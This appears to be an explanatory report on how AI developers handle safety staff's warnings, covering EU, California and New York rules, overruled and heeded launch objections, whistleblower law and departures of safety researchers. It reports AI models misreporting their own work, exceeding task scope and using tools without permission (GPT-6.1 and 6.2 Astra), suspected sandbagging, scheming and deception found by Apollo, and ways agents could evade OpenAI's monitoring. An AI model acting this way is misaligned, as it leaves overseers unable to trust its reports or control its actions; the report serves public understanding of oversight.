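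The code is the only one of the three texts that directly addresses resources for safety staff. Signatories must define "clear responsibilities" for systemic risk at all levels of the company, and their management must ensure that the people responsible get appropriate resources. The code lists "human resources", "financial resources", "computational resources" and access to information. This duty could address shortages like the one at OpenAI, which broke its promise of compute to its Superalignment team, although "appropriate" is open to wide interpretation. The code also calls on companies to promote a healthy risk culture, for example by letting staff challenge decisions about systemic risk and giving those who assess it enough independence.

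Signatories may proceed with a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. They write the criteria themselves, but the European Commission can now question their decision. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to fine developers under the AI Act, and it can require them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for catastrophic risks. The framework must describe the company's "internal governance practices" and how it reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. A company that makes an important change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. Violations can cost up to $1 million each. The law's whistleblower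 protections also give staff an anonymous way to report dangers inside the company.

California's SB 53 makes a company's own rules enforceable but leaves their content largely to the company, so a developer that promises little can comply easily. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework includes an instruction to halt development at the Critical level. The company's official framework under SB 53, the Frontier Governance Framework, does not repeat that instruction, so it is unclear whether breaking it would violate the law.

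New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Like SB 53, it requires large developers to publish a safety framework. They must also report a serious safety incident to the state within 72 hours. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would also have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version dropped that ban after negotiations with Governor Kathy Hochul.

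METR (2025) published a template for company frameworks that marks which passages derive from SB 53 and which from the EU code, and adds best practices that neither text spells out. It includes a structured process for deciding whether to proceed with a model. A company can use the template to do more than the law requires, and there is a good deal more to do. None of the three texts

- sets a minimum number of safety staff or a minimum share of compute;
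- gives any safety officer a veto;
- makes executives answer a safety team's objection in writing before a launch;
- bars the person responsible for revenue from approving a release;
- makes a company get a government's permission before it releases a model.

### Internal audit and outside evaluators

Banks and many other large companies have internal auditors who report directly to the board and check whether managers follow company procedures. Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, has argued that AI developers need them too. Auditors could find safety procedures that don't work and give directors a more accurate picture of the risks. The Future of Life Institute asks Google DeepMind for an independent audit, and the EU code mentions internal audit as one way to check how a company manages systemic risk.

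An auditor would be well placed to notice failures like the one that preceded the Hugging Face breach, when one team's warning in May did not reach the people who decided in July to resume testing. But audits usually examine what has already happened, and a developer may release its next model before the auditors finish reviewing the last one. Good auditors would need technical knowledge that is scarce and expensive. They would also still be employees, though they could go directly to the board.

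Outside evaluators who work inside the company could be more independent. In his November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law that would place them in frontier developers. He also wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

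The US nuclear regulator sets a precedent by stationing its own inspectors at every working plant. An experiment at OpenAI also suggests that access helps. Two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing the company's system for monitoring its agents. METR reported in October 2026 that they had found several ways an agent could avoid it. But OpenAI had invited them, and a company could decline to invite anyone, or choose evaluators it expected to be lenient.

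David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. The worry is that large companies will shape rules that they can afford to follow and smaller rivals can't. This is a reasonable concern about any proposal from a company's chief executive, but a law could limit the burden by covering only the few developers with the most powerful models. Evaluators would also see valuable secrets, so the company would need to trust them and protect its systems against theft. Inspectors who spend years in the same building may come to see problems as the staff do, which is one reason to rotate them.

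Safety advocates had the opposite complaint about a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress and that Politico published in October 2026. The Next Web reported that the bill would not have required evaluators to have a licence, and would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. That would be very hard for a regulator to show with a worrying test result and a few days until launch. Under such a law, an evaluator who objected to an ordinary release would be more independent than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group but would also have no power to stop the release.

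## Launches that safety staff opposed, and what happened

Safety staff can usually only advise on a launch, and executives decide whether to follow that advice. Press reports and court documents describe several products that companies released over staff objections or without a required review, and a few that they held back after a warning.

### Google's chatbots

Google released Bard over its reviewers' objections, but about two years earlier it had refused to release a chatbot for safety reasons. Two of its researchers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, had built the chatbot, later named LaMDA, and pressed for a public release. Executives told them it fell short of the company's standards for safety and fairness, the Wall Street Journal reported in 2023. The two researchers left in 2021 and founded Character.AI. Several families later sued that company, alleging that its chatbots had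 harmed their children. The lawsuits give Google's caution some support, though Character.AI's product was different.

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google hurried to respond with Bard, a chatbot built on LaMDA. In April 2023, Bloomberg reported, based on internal documents and interviews with 18 current and former employees, that one tester had called Bard a "pathological liar". Another had found that its scuba diving advice would probably lead to serious injury or death. An employee had posted "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch" in an internal group, where nearly 7,000 people saw the message.

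In March, the Google team that reviewed AI products for risk submitted an evaluation concluding that Bard was not ready because it could cause harm. Bloomberg reported that Jen Gennai, who led the team, overruled it. The New York Times reported that two reviewers had recommended blocking the launch and that Gennai had changed their document. Gennai said she had corrected inaccurate assumptions, added risks to the list, and passed the analysis to senior leaders, who decided to go ahead. On March 21, Google released Bard as an experiment in the United States and Britain, warning users that it could be wrong.

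This evidence is good because it combines documents, many witnesses and a named manager, Gennai, whose account differs from Bloomberg's mainly on who made the decision. The reviewers were right that Bard would invent facts, but its advice caused no widely reported injury. Google's leaders could fairly argue that a clearly labelled experiment carried less risk than a finished product. But chatbots still made things up, as they had in 2021, and the biggest change in Google's position since then was that it now had a successful rival.

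### The GPT-4 test in India

Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to approve major releases of OpenAI's models. In 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in Bing in India without that approval. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the test to the New York Times in June 2024. Microsoft first denied that the test had used GPT-4. After the article appeared, it confirmed that Bing had mixed in results from an early version of the model and that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand.

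The test began before the people who could have objected had reviewed it, so there was no objection to overrule. In November 2022, a user in India complained on a Microsoft support forum about a rude chatbot called Sidney. It isn't clear which model wrote the chatbot's replies, but they resemble what journalists and other users encountered when Microsoft launched the new Bing worldwide in February 2023.

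OpenAI's directors seem to have learned of the test in India by accident. According to the New Yorker's April 2026 investigation, Sam Altman told them at a meeting in December 2022 that a safety panel had approved several disputed features of GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director, asked for the paperwork and found that the panel had not approved the most controversial ones. As Tasha McCauley, another director, was leaving the meeting, an employee asked whether she knew about the breach in India, which Altman had not mentioned during hours of briefing.

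Toner and McCauley later voted to fire Altman, so they have an interest in how people see his conduct. But Toner's claim is easier to check than most because it depends on whether approval records exist. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, described a similar episode in testimony for the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. She said under oath that Altman had wrongly told her the company's lawyers thought a new model didn't need to go through the safety board, and that she checked with the company's top lawyer before acting on what he said. A safety review protects users only if someone checks the record when executives say the review is complete or unnecessary.

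### OpenAI's adult mode

In October 2025 Altman announced that ChatGPT would soon allow erotica for adults who had verified their age. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that Ryan Beiermeister, who led OpenAI's product policy team, had told colleagues she opposed the plan. She worried that it would harm some users. She also doubted that the company could keep adult content away from teenagers, or that its measures against child exploitation material were good enough.

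OpenAI dismissed Beiermeister in January 2026, saying she had discriminated against a male colleague on the basis of sex. She told the Journal the allegation was absolutely false. OpenAI said she had made valuable contributions and her departure had nothing to do with any issue she had raised. The Journal's report establishes that OpenAI dismissed her after she objected, but it doesn't establish the motive, which the company's investigation file might show.

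In March the Journal reported that OpenAI's outside advisers on well-being had also warned against the plan, and that one had said the company risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". The Journal also reported that OpenAI's age-prediction system had at one point mistaken about 12% of minors for adults, an error that would lead ChatGPT to offer them adult content.

OpenAI postponed the launch more than once. Later that March, the Financial Times reported that the company had put the plan on hold indefinitely after staff and investors raised concerns. Executives had set aside Beiermeister's warning when she gave it, but they stopped before releasing the product. The reported error rate may have contributed to that decision by giving managers a way to measure her doubt about protecting teenagers, though investors' unease may have mattered as much.

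### Grok and Meta's companion chatbots

The Washington Post reported in February 2026 that staff at X, Musk's social network, had repeatedly warned managers that its AI tools could let people make sexual images of children and celebrities. X belongs to xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok. The Post also reported that xAI's safety team had only two or three members for much of 2025. CNN had reported in January, citing an unnamed source, that Musk was unhappy about what he saw as excessive restrictions on Grok, and that three members of the safety team had recently left.

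In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok to undress people in photographs, and it often did. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok. Regulators in several countries opened investigations, and in mid-January xAI restricted the editing of images of real people.

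The outcome closely matched the reported warning. But the warning is known from anonymous accounts, which don't establish exactly what staff told Musk or whether he personally rejected it.

The evidence about Meta is better because it includes internal messages, which New Mexico's attorney general filed in court as part of a child safety lawsuit against the company. Reuters reported in January 2026 that the filings show Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, approved minors' access to companion chatbots that safety staff had warned were capable of sexual conversations. Ravi Sinha, the head of child safety policy, objected to letting adults create romantic companions portrayed as under 18. In another message, an employee wrote that staff had pushed to let parents turn the chatbots off, but that managers had refused, citing a decision by Zuckerberg.

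Meta replied that the state had chosen the documents selectively, and that they showed Zuckerberg directing that younger users not have access to sexually explicit companions. Both sides' accounts could be true, because he may have wanted to ban explicit talk but rejected the stricter limits that staff thought necessary to enforce that ban. The Journal found in April 2025 that Meta's chatbots would engage in sexual role-play with accounts registered to teenagers. Meta called the tests manufactured but changed the product. In January 2026 it suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built a new version.

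### The Tumbler Ridge attacker

Staff can also disagree with executives about an individual user long after a launch. In June 2025 OpenAI's automated systems flagged a ChatGPT user who had described scenes of gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees discussed what to do, and some urged OpenAI's leaders to alert the Canadian police, the Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026. OpenAI banned the account, but its leaders decided not to alert the police.

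On February 10, 2026, the same person killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. OpenAI then contacted the police. It confirmed that it had considered reporting the account in 2025, but said the activity had not met its standard of a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. The company later loosened that standard and told the Canadian government that it would have reported the account under the new one. Altman apologised to the town in April.

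The main facts are reliable because OpenAI confirmed them. The decision not to call the police is hard to judge, even though an attack followed. Many people write violent fiction or voice violent fantasies, and very few of them attack anyone, so a company that reported them all would send the police to thousands of harmless users. But the employees who wanted to call the police had read this user's messages, which gave them much more information than an automatic flag does. No one can know whether a report would have prevented the attack.

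### OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra

In the clearest public case of a company heeding its safety staff, OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra on September 28, 2026, after researchers raised concerns about it during internal testing. The company had planned to release the model in ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex a few weeks later, in October. Zeff (2026) first reported the decision in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*.

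Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, told the Journal that GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest with users than its predecessor had been about what it had and hadn't done. It also did worse on what OpenAI calls "scope authorization", meaning whether a model stays within the task it was given. It would continue without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

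These faults make each other worse. Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy a folder, and it also deletes files from a shared drive. If the agent reports the deletion, the user can restore the files the same day, but otherwise the user may not notice until the backups have expired.

Kanchwala (2026) noted in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that the Journal did not identify the two evaluations. The system card for GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, suggests what they may have involved. OpenAI tested whether that model obeyed restrictions, including warnings and the decisions of an automatic reviewer, and whether it would exploit a honeypot, a tempting target planted by testers. OpenAI also tested for deception in coding tasks and in a task with a broken search tool. GPT-6.1 Astra may have failed later versions of these tests.

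Jain gave the company's reasons, but the reports attribute the decision to OpenAI as a whole. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision, so Altman presumably made this one or accepted it.

News organisations described the decision differently. The Journal and Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, wrote that OpenAI was scrapping the release, while Beaumont (2026), writing for the Associated Press in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, called it a delay. Both descriptions are defensible. OpenAI abandoned that version, but it planned to build later GPT-6 models on the same base model, according to Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, a commentary in the newsletter Transformer. OpenAI also did not abandon the whole 6.1 generation. It sold a smaller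 model called GPT-6.1 Sol, and its safety site, *Deployment safety*, lists a system card addendum for another, GPT-6.1 Terra.

The cancellation came at a bad time for OpenAI, the day before its annual developer conference, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. Jackson expected people to suspect a publicity stunt, since a model too dangerous to release sounds impressive, but pointed out that investors had been reacting badly to safety scares. OpenAI was under unusual pressure to be careful. Its agents had broken into other organisations' systems that summer, and Beaumont reported that the company had paused training of its most advanced models only a week before the cancellation.

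After releasing a GPT-4o update that flattered users, OpenAI promised to block launches over bad model behaviour, and it kept that promise with GPT-6.1 Astra. The researchers who raised concerns about Astra had test results to support them, while the testers in 2025 had only a feeling that the GPT-4o update was off, so the case does not show what OpenAI would do about a similar feeling today.

### How GPT-6.2 Astra passed

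OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, 50 days after cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra. The new model beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, and cost less than a third as much to run, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). OpenAI also cut the price for developers by 20%.

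According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks, which suggests that the company had made progress on scope. But the model more often left obstacles out of its reports to users, the same general kind of dishonesty that had helped stop GPT-6.1 Astra.

OpenAI may have had good reason to treat the two models differently. GPT-6.1 Astra may have done much worse, and its dishonesty came with a tendency to exceed its instructions. OpenAI could also reduce the newer model's omissions by adding instructions in Codex. A less favourable explanation is that the company had already given up one launch, wanted a new flagship model, and accepted a fault it would have rejected in September. To choose between these explanations, outsiders would need both models' scores on the same tests and the score OpenAI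 required. The GPT-6.2 system card has a section on these omissions, but it compares the model with GPT-6 Astra, not GPT-6.1 Astra.

The newer results also call for caution because GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did. Mowshowitz argued that tests become more misleading as models improve, so similar scores may mean that safety is getting worse. On that view, GPT-6.1 Astra could have looked worse partly because it hid its behaviour less well. Nobody has shown that this happened, but a company that cancels models for failing visible tests has to make sure it isn't merely selecting models that are better at passing them.

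OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September raised a similar problem. Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, wrote that he was "very worried" the model was sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, on safety-related tasks it didn't like, according to the newsletter Transformer. OpenAI conceded in the system card that it would probably be unable to catch a model that did this covertly. The card also contained evidence in the model's favour. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra produced about half as many serious misalignment flags as GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, an analysis by the consultancy Futurum Group.

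Williams raised a concern about the model, but it isn't clear that he opposed its release, so this doesn't count as an overruled objection. Still, a good test result can't fully answer a concern that the model may be manipulating tests. A company that acts only on measured failures will tend to miss such a danger.

### Other warnings that companies heeded

OpenAI's break with the companion app Replika is an older and less certain example. The New York Times reported that OpenAI staff argued over the app and that the two companies later stopped working together, but this doesn't prove that the critics persuaded anyone. OpenAI barred developers from using its technology for adult content, but four years later it was planning adult content of its own.

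Altman delayed OpenAI's open-weight model in July 2025, about a week before its planned release, to allow more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas, according to PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* (2025). Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so the developer can't withdraw it if a fault appears later. Extra testing before release therefore matters more than it does for ChatGPT, which OpenAI can change within hours. OpenAI released the model in August. Altman did not mention any objection from staff, and he may have ordered the tests without one.

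The best-documented warning at Anthropic came from an outside group, Apollo Research, which tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 in 2025. Apollo advised against releasing the model, even for use inside Anthropic, because it schemed and deceived so readily. Anthropic published this advice in its system card and released a later version, in which it said it had largely fixed the problem. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing an embarrassing result, but the early version was unfinished, and the company might have continued training it whatever Apollo recommended.

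Anthropic and Google have also limited access to their models with the strongest hacking abilities. Futurum Group reported that Anthropic offered this limited access through its Glasswing programme, Google through a scheme for vetted defenders, and OpenAI through its Daybreak programme. Before GPT-6 Astra was released, Fortune (2026) reported that only a handful of partners would get the model's most advanced cyber capabilities. These restrictions show that companies will give up some sales because of a severe risk. They are weaker evidence about how companies treat dissent, since executives and safety staff may have agreed from the start.

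Google's refusal to release LaMDA is its clearest known example of restraint over a chatbot. The researchers who built LaMDA wanted to launch it and executives refused, which is the reverse of what happened with Bard.

### What separates the two groups

The cases in the table do not consistently show companies heeding objections based on measurements and overruling those based on judgement, although Bard and GPT-6.1 Astra suggest that pattern. Staff who opposed Bard had alarming examples and a written evaluation, but apparently no agreed test that Bard had failed. GPT-6.1 Astra had measurable regressions.

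| Case | Basis of the warning | Relevant rule at the time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bard | Reviewers' evaluation and examples of dangerous answers | No known rule that bound executives | Released as an experiment |
| GPT-4 in India | None, because the review came too late | Joint safety board had to approve | Tested without approval |
| Adult mode | Staff judgement, later an error rate | No known rule | Postponed, then put on hold |
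| Grok's image tools | Prediction of misuse | No known rule | Released, later restricted |
| Meta's companions | Prediction of sexual conversations | No known rule | Released to minors, later suspended for them |
| Tumbler Ridge | Employees' reading of violent messages | Credible and imminent risk | Account banned, police not told |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Worse results than its predecessor | A "bar" with no known pass mark | Cancelled |
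| GPT-6.2 Astra | Worse results on some honesty tests | A "bar" with no known pass mark | Released |

Both OpenAI models at the bottom of the table had measured regressions, but the company released one of them. A bad score therefore makes a warning harder to dismiss, but someone still has to judge how much the regression matters.

Fixed rules did not consistently help the people giving the warnings either. In India a rule required approval, but nobody enforced it before the test. A strict threshold can also shield executives from criticism as well as constrain them to protect the public. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI's leaders applied a threshold that favoured doing less than some employees wanted.

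Even a detailed threshold needs interpretation. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said that a model reaches its Critical level for cyberattacks if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". Staff must decide how many systems count as "many" and which are "hardened". The company also chooses what happens when a model reaches the threshold. When GPT-6 Astra reached the Critical level, OpenAI added safeguards and released it.

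How much a company would lose by waiting seems to matter at least as much as the kind of evidence. When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, customers could still use GPT-6 Astra, and the company expected to have a better model soon. Google had no popular chatbot to fall back on in March 2023. Meta's managers feared missing the next big consumer product, and limits on companions for teenagers might have lasted for years. A delay of a few weeks is much easier to accept than a permanent restriction on a product, even if the warnings behind them are equally sound.

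The position of the person giving the warning may also matter. Jain, who ran safety systems, publicly defended the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra. At Google, the reviewers' manager disagreed with them about how to present the risks, so executives never received the recommendation in its original form. But Beiermeister was also a senior leader, and she lost the argument in 2025.

Timing complicates all these comparisons. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra after a summer of widely reported incidents, when Altman was publicly supporting a slowdown. OpenAI might not have cancelled the model over the same test results a year earlier.

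### Why there is no rate of overruling

These cases can't show how often companies overrule their safety staff. An overruled employee may be angry enough to call a reporter, and a harmful launch can lead to a lawsuit that makes internal messages public. When an executive agrees to fix a fault, there is usually no victim, lawsuit or news story.

Suppose a company receives 100 serious objections, heeds 80 and overrules 20. If the public learns of half the overruled objections but only one in 20 of the heeded ones, it will hear of 10 that were overruled and 4 that were heeded. Someone counting only the public cases would conclude that the company overruled its staff 71% of the time, rather than 20%.

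Publicly known cases can also understate how often a company overrules safety staff, because it may advertise its restraint and keep its dissenters quiet. If a company overruled 80 objections and heeded 20, but the public learned of only 8 that were overruled and 10 that were heeded, the apparent share overruled would be 44% instead of 80%.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework already requires a record of its Safety Advisory Group's recommendations. If the company published how many launches the group had advised against or wanted to delay, and how many of those went ahead unchanged, outsiders could calculate how often one company overruled its advisory group on severe risks. That rate would still leave out objections like those to HH, which never had to go before the group.

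## What staff can do once overruled, and how far to trust their accounts

An employee whose objection has failed can appeal inside the company, report the matter to a regulator, resign, or speak in public. Each step usually requires a greater personal sacrifice than the one before. Most of what outsiders know comes from people who spoke in public, so the sacrifice involved affects which accounts they hear.

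### Appeals inside the company

At OpenAI, an employee who disagrees with a launch can go to a manager, then to the Safety Advisory Group, and in principle to the board's Safety and Security Committee. The company also has an anonymous hotline, and it published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024. Anthropic's May 2025 safety policy promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches of it.

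These channels work best when someone has broken a rule, because an employee can show, for example, that a required test never took place. An employee who thinks executives misjudged a risk has to persuade those same executives, who may not think the employee should have a say. The Decoder reported that when OpenAI staff raised concerns about the company's Pentagon contracts, Sam Altman told them "You don't get to weigh in on that". He was talking about military operations, not the release of a model.

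Bypassing executives to take a concern to the board can be risky. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on OpenAI's Superalignment team, has said he got a formal warning for sending several directors a memo about weak protection against theft of the company's secrets. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. He said he had only shared a planning document with three outside researchers, after removing the sensitive parts. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to his dismissal.

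### Reports to a regulator

California's SB 53 bars developers of frontier models from punishing some AI safety staff for reporting a danger, or using a contract to silence them. The protection applies only if the report meets three conditions.

- The employee's job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.
- The employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated SB 53, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. Such a risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
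- The report goes to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with authority over the employee or the power to investigate.

Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for reporting dangers, send monthly updates to anyone who reports one, and brief their directors on these reports every quarter. If an employee sues and shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have dismissed them anyway.

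SB 53 may not protect contractors, or engineers on product teams who happen to notice a fault. It does not protect anyone who goes to a journalist or an outside research group. It also does little for staff who worry about harm to individual users, such as the testers who disliked OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update. California's general whistleblower law might have helped those testers, but only if they reasonably believed that the company had broken some other law.

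Federal law protects AI staff only in certain situations. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) protections cover people who report securities fraud, and a 2016 law protects people who disclose a trade secret to the government in confidence to report a suspected violation of the law. Neither covers someone who reports a model that is dangerous but legal.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would fill much of that gap. It would cover contractors and both current and former employees, and would protect reports that a company had failed to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. Staff could report to federal regulators or Congress, and no employment contract could waive their rights. Congress had apparently not passed the bill by early December 2026. If the bill doesn't pass before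 the new Congress meets in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The EU goes further in one respect. Since August 2026, its general whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act, and they can protect people who go public after the authorities fail to act or when danger is imminent. It is less clear how much these rules help an employee in San Francisco.

### The three researchers OpenAI dismissed

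Around the end of September 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Wall Street Journal broke the story on October 1. OpenAI told reporters that the three had violated its rules on sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reported that after the researchers published a reply, the company also accused them of a "significant breach of trust". OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" but did not identify the information involved, according to Chan's Associated Press report, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

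The researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni give their side in an open letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Their three accounts differ a good deal.

- Korbak was the technical contact for METR when it investigated the Hugging Face breach. He said that OpenAI had dismissed him over how he communicated with METR, which was his job, at a time when the company was still writing the rules for such an investigation.
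- Balesni was working with other companies on a commitment to keep models' reasoning readable by monitors. He said that he had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from what he shared.
- Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting. She said that she had asked the IT department to remove her access, that it failed to do so, and that she later opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes.

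All three denied leaking to the press. If their accounts are complete, dismissal looks harsh, especially for Wang. But they have an obvious interest in how people see their conduct, and OpenAI holds the records that could contradict them, including logs of how many emails Wang opened and Korbak's correspondence with METR.

Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's former chief futurist, objected that the company had explained too little. According to the Chinese technology site ifanr, he accepted that safety researchers can't have unlimited freedom to disclose technical secrets, but thought only certain kinds of information could justify such a drastic and potentially damaging step. Achiam had left in July, so he presumably had no inside knowledge of the investigation, but his point doesn't depend on it. OpenAI could name the kind of information without revealing its contents, or ask the board's safety committee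 to review the case and publish a conclusion.

SB 53 would probably not have helped Korbak or Balesni, even if everything they said is true. METR is a nonprofit and the other AI companies are private businesses, so the law does not protect disclosures to them. Safety staff who work with outside experts every day therefore depend on their company's own rules, and the researchers' main complaint was that nobody could tell what those rules were anymore.

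They also warned that the dismissals had frightened their former colleagues, which is plausible but hard to measure. According to the letter, 394 OpenAI employees had signed a public petition on pacing AI development, which suggests that many felt free to speak before the dismissals. The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their case to limit METR's access. METR published a critical review of OpenAI's monitoring on October 22, but it described the system as of July, so it can't show whether access has narrowed since.

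### Resignation and the exit agreements

Until May 2024, critics who left OpenAI could lose vested equity, meaning equity they had already earned, on top of their salary. The company paid its staff partly in equity, a stake in its future value, and people normally keep vested equity when they leave. Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, and that they could lose their vested equity if they didn't sign within 60 days. The agreement also barred them from mentioning that it existed, so outsiders couldn't tell whether a former employee who stayed silent was content or had signed away the right to complain.

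Daniel Kokotajlo, who left in April 2024, refused to sign. He expected to lose equity worth about $1.7 million, most of what his family owned.

After Piper's report, Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the clause should never have been in its documents, and that he hadn't known about it. Vox then published 2023 company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI broad powers over former employees' equity. The signature makes his ignorance harder to excuse, though it doesn't prove that he read the relevant passages, since chief executives sign many long documents.

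Within days OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their vested equity. It released them from their promise not to criticise the company, unless the promise was mutual, and removed that promise from its standard exit papers. They were still bound by confidentiality. That July, The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements could also discourage staff from talking to regulators. OpenAI replied that its policy protected such disclosures.

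Like OpenAI, Anthropic used such clauses. In July 2024 one of its co-founders acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had barred criticism, and said the company would not enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns. Anthropic is not known to have threatened anyone's vested equity.

### What former safety staff have said

Jan Leike, the head of alignment at OpenAI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that "safety culture and processes" had lost out to "shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He had argued with the company's leaders and seen them refuse his team compute, so his account was firsthand. Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do. Later that month, Leike joined Anthropic, a direct competitor.

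John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who took over much of Leike's work, also moved to Anthropic that summer. But he said OpenAI's leaders were committed to alignment research and that he was not leaving for lack of support for it. Both men were senior enough to know how much support the research had. The company had broken a specific promise of compute to Leike's team, and Schulman may have been judging what he was offered afterwards.

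William Saunders worked at OpenAI for three years, finally on the Superalignment team, and left in February 2024. That September he told a US Senate subcommittee that for long periods he and hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed the company's access controls and stolen its most advanced models, including GPT-4. This claim is stronger than a complaint about priorities, because Saunders had used those systems and a security audit could prove him wrong. He also told senators that he had lost faith in OpenAI to make responsible decisions about artificial general intelligence on its own. His access gave him less of an advantage in making that judgement, because it concerns the future.

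Steven Adler left OpenAI in late 2024 and then called the race to build AGI a "very risky gamble" (Nolan, 2025, *Another OpenAI researcher quits*). He wrote an essay in The New York Times in October 2025, when Altman had just announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults and that OpenAI had largely dealt with the chatbot's mental health risks. Adler had led product safety at OpenAI in 2021, when his team found people using a game built on the company's technology for violent sexual fantasies, some involving children. In the essay, he doubted that OpenAI had solved the mental health problems and asked it to publish regular figures to prove it.

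Adler knew about 2021 first-hand, but he had been gone for almost a year and couldn't know how well the new safeguards worked, so it was sensible of him to demand figures. Ryan Beiermeister, who was still inside the company, also opposed the plan.

Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, but he didn't specify why he was leaving, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Two weeks later Anthropic dropped its promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind. Sharma named no decision in his letter, so it isn't enough to show that he resigned over this change or that anyone overruled him.

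Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of pretraining work there and at OpenAI, and accused both companies of acting irresponsibly (paddo, 2026, *I Agree With Jacob*). He didn't work on safety, so he knew less than Leike or Sharma about particular warnings. But Evan Hubinger, who still leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Hubinger knew the subject better than Coxon and had more to lose by agreeing.

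### Robinson's case against trial and error

David Robinson's October 2026 essay for The Atlantic, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", has the most developed argument of these accounts. In it, he criticises a system he had helped to build. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches. Ifanr credits him with leading the drafting of the company's current Preparedness Framework, while Reuters says only that he helped to draft it.

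Robinson criticized OpenAI's iterative deployment, its habit of releasing first and fixing later. He wrote that this method "guarantees periodic failures", and that their scale grows as models become more capable (Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026)). He cited Paul Christiano, who had recently joined the board's safety committee and thought there was a real risk of an irreversible loss of control in the near future. Robinson argued that if Christiano is right, a company has to get things nearly right the first time, because it may be unable to correct a mistake.

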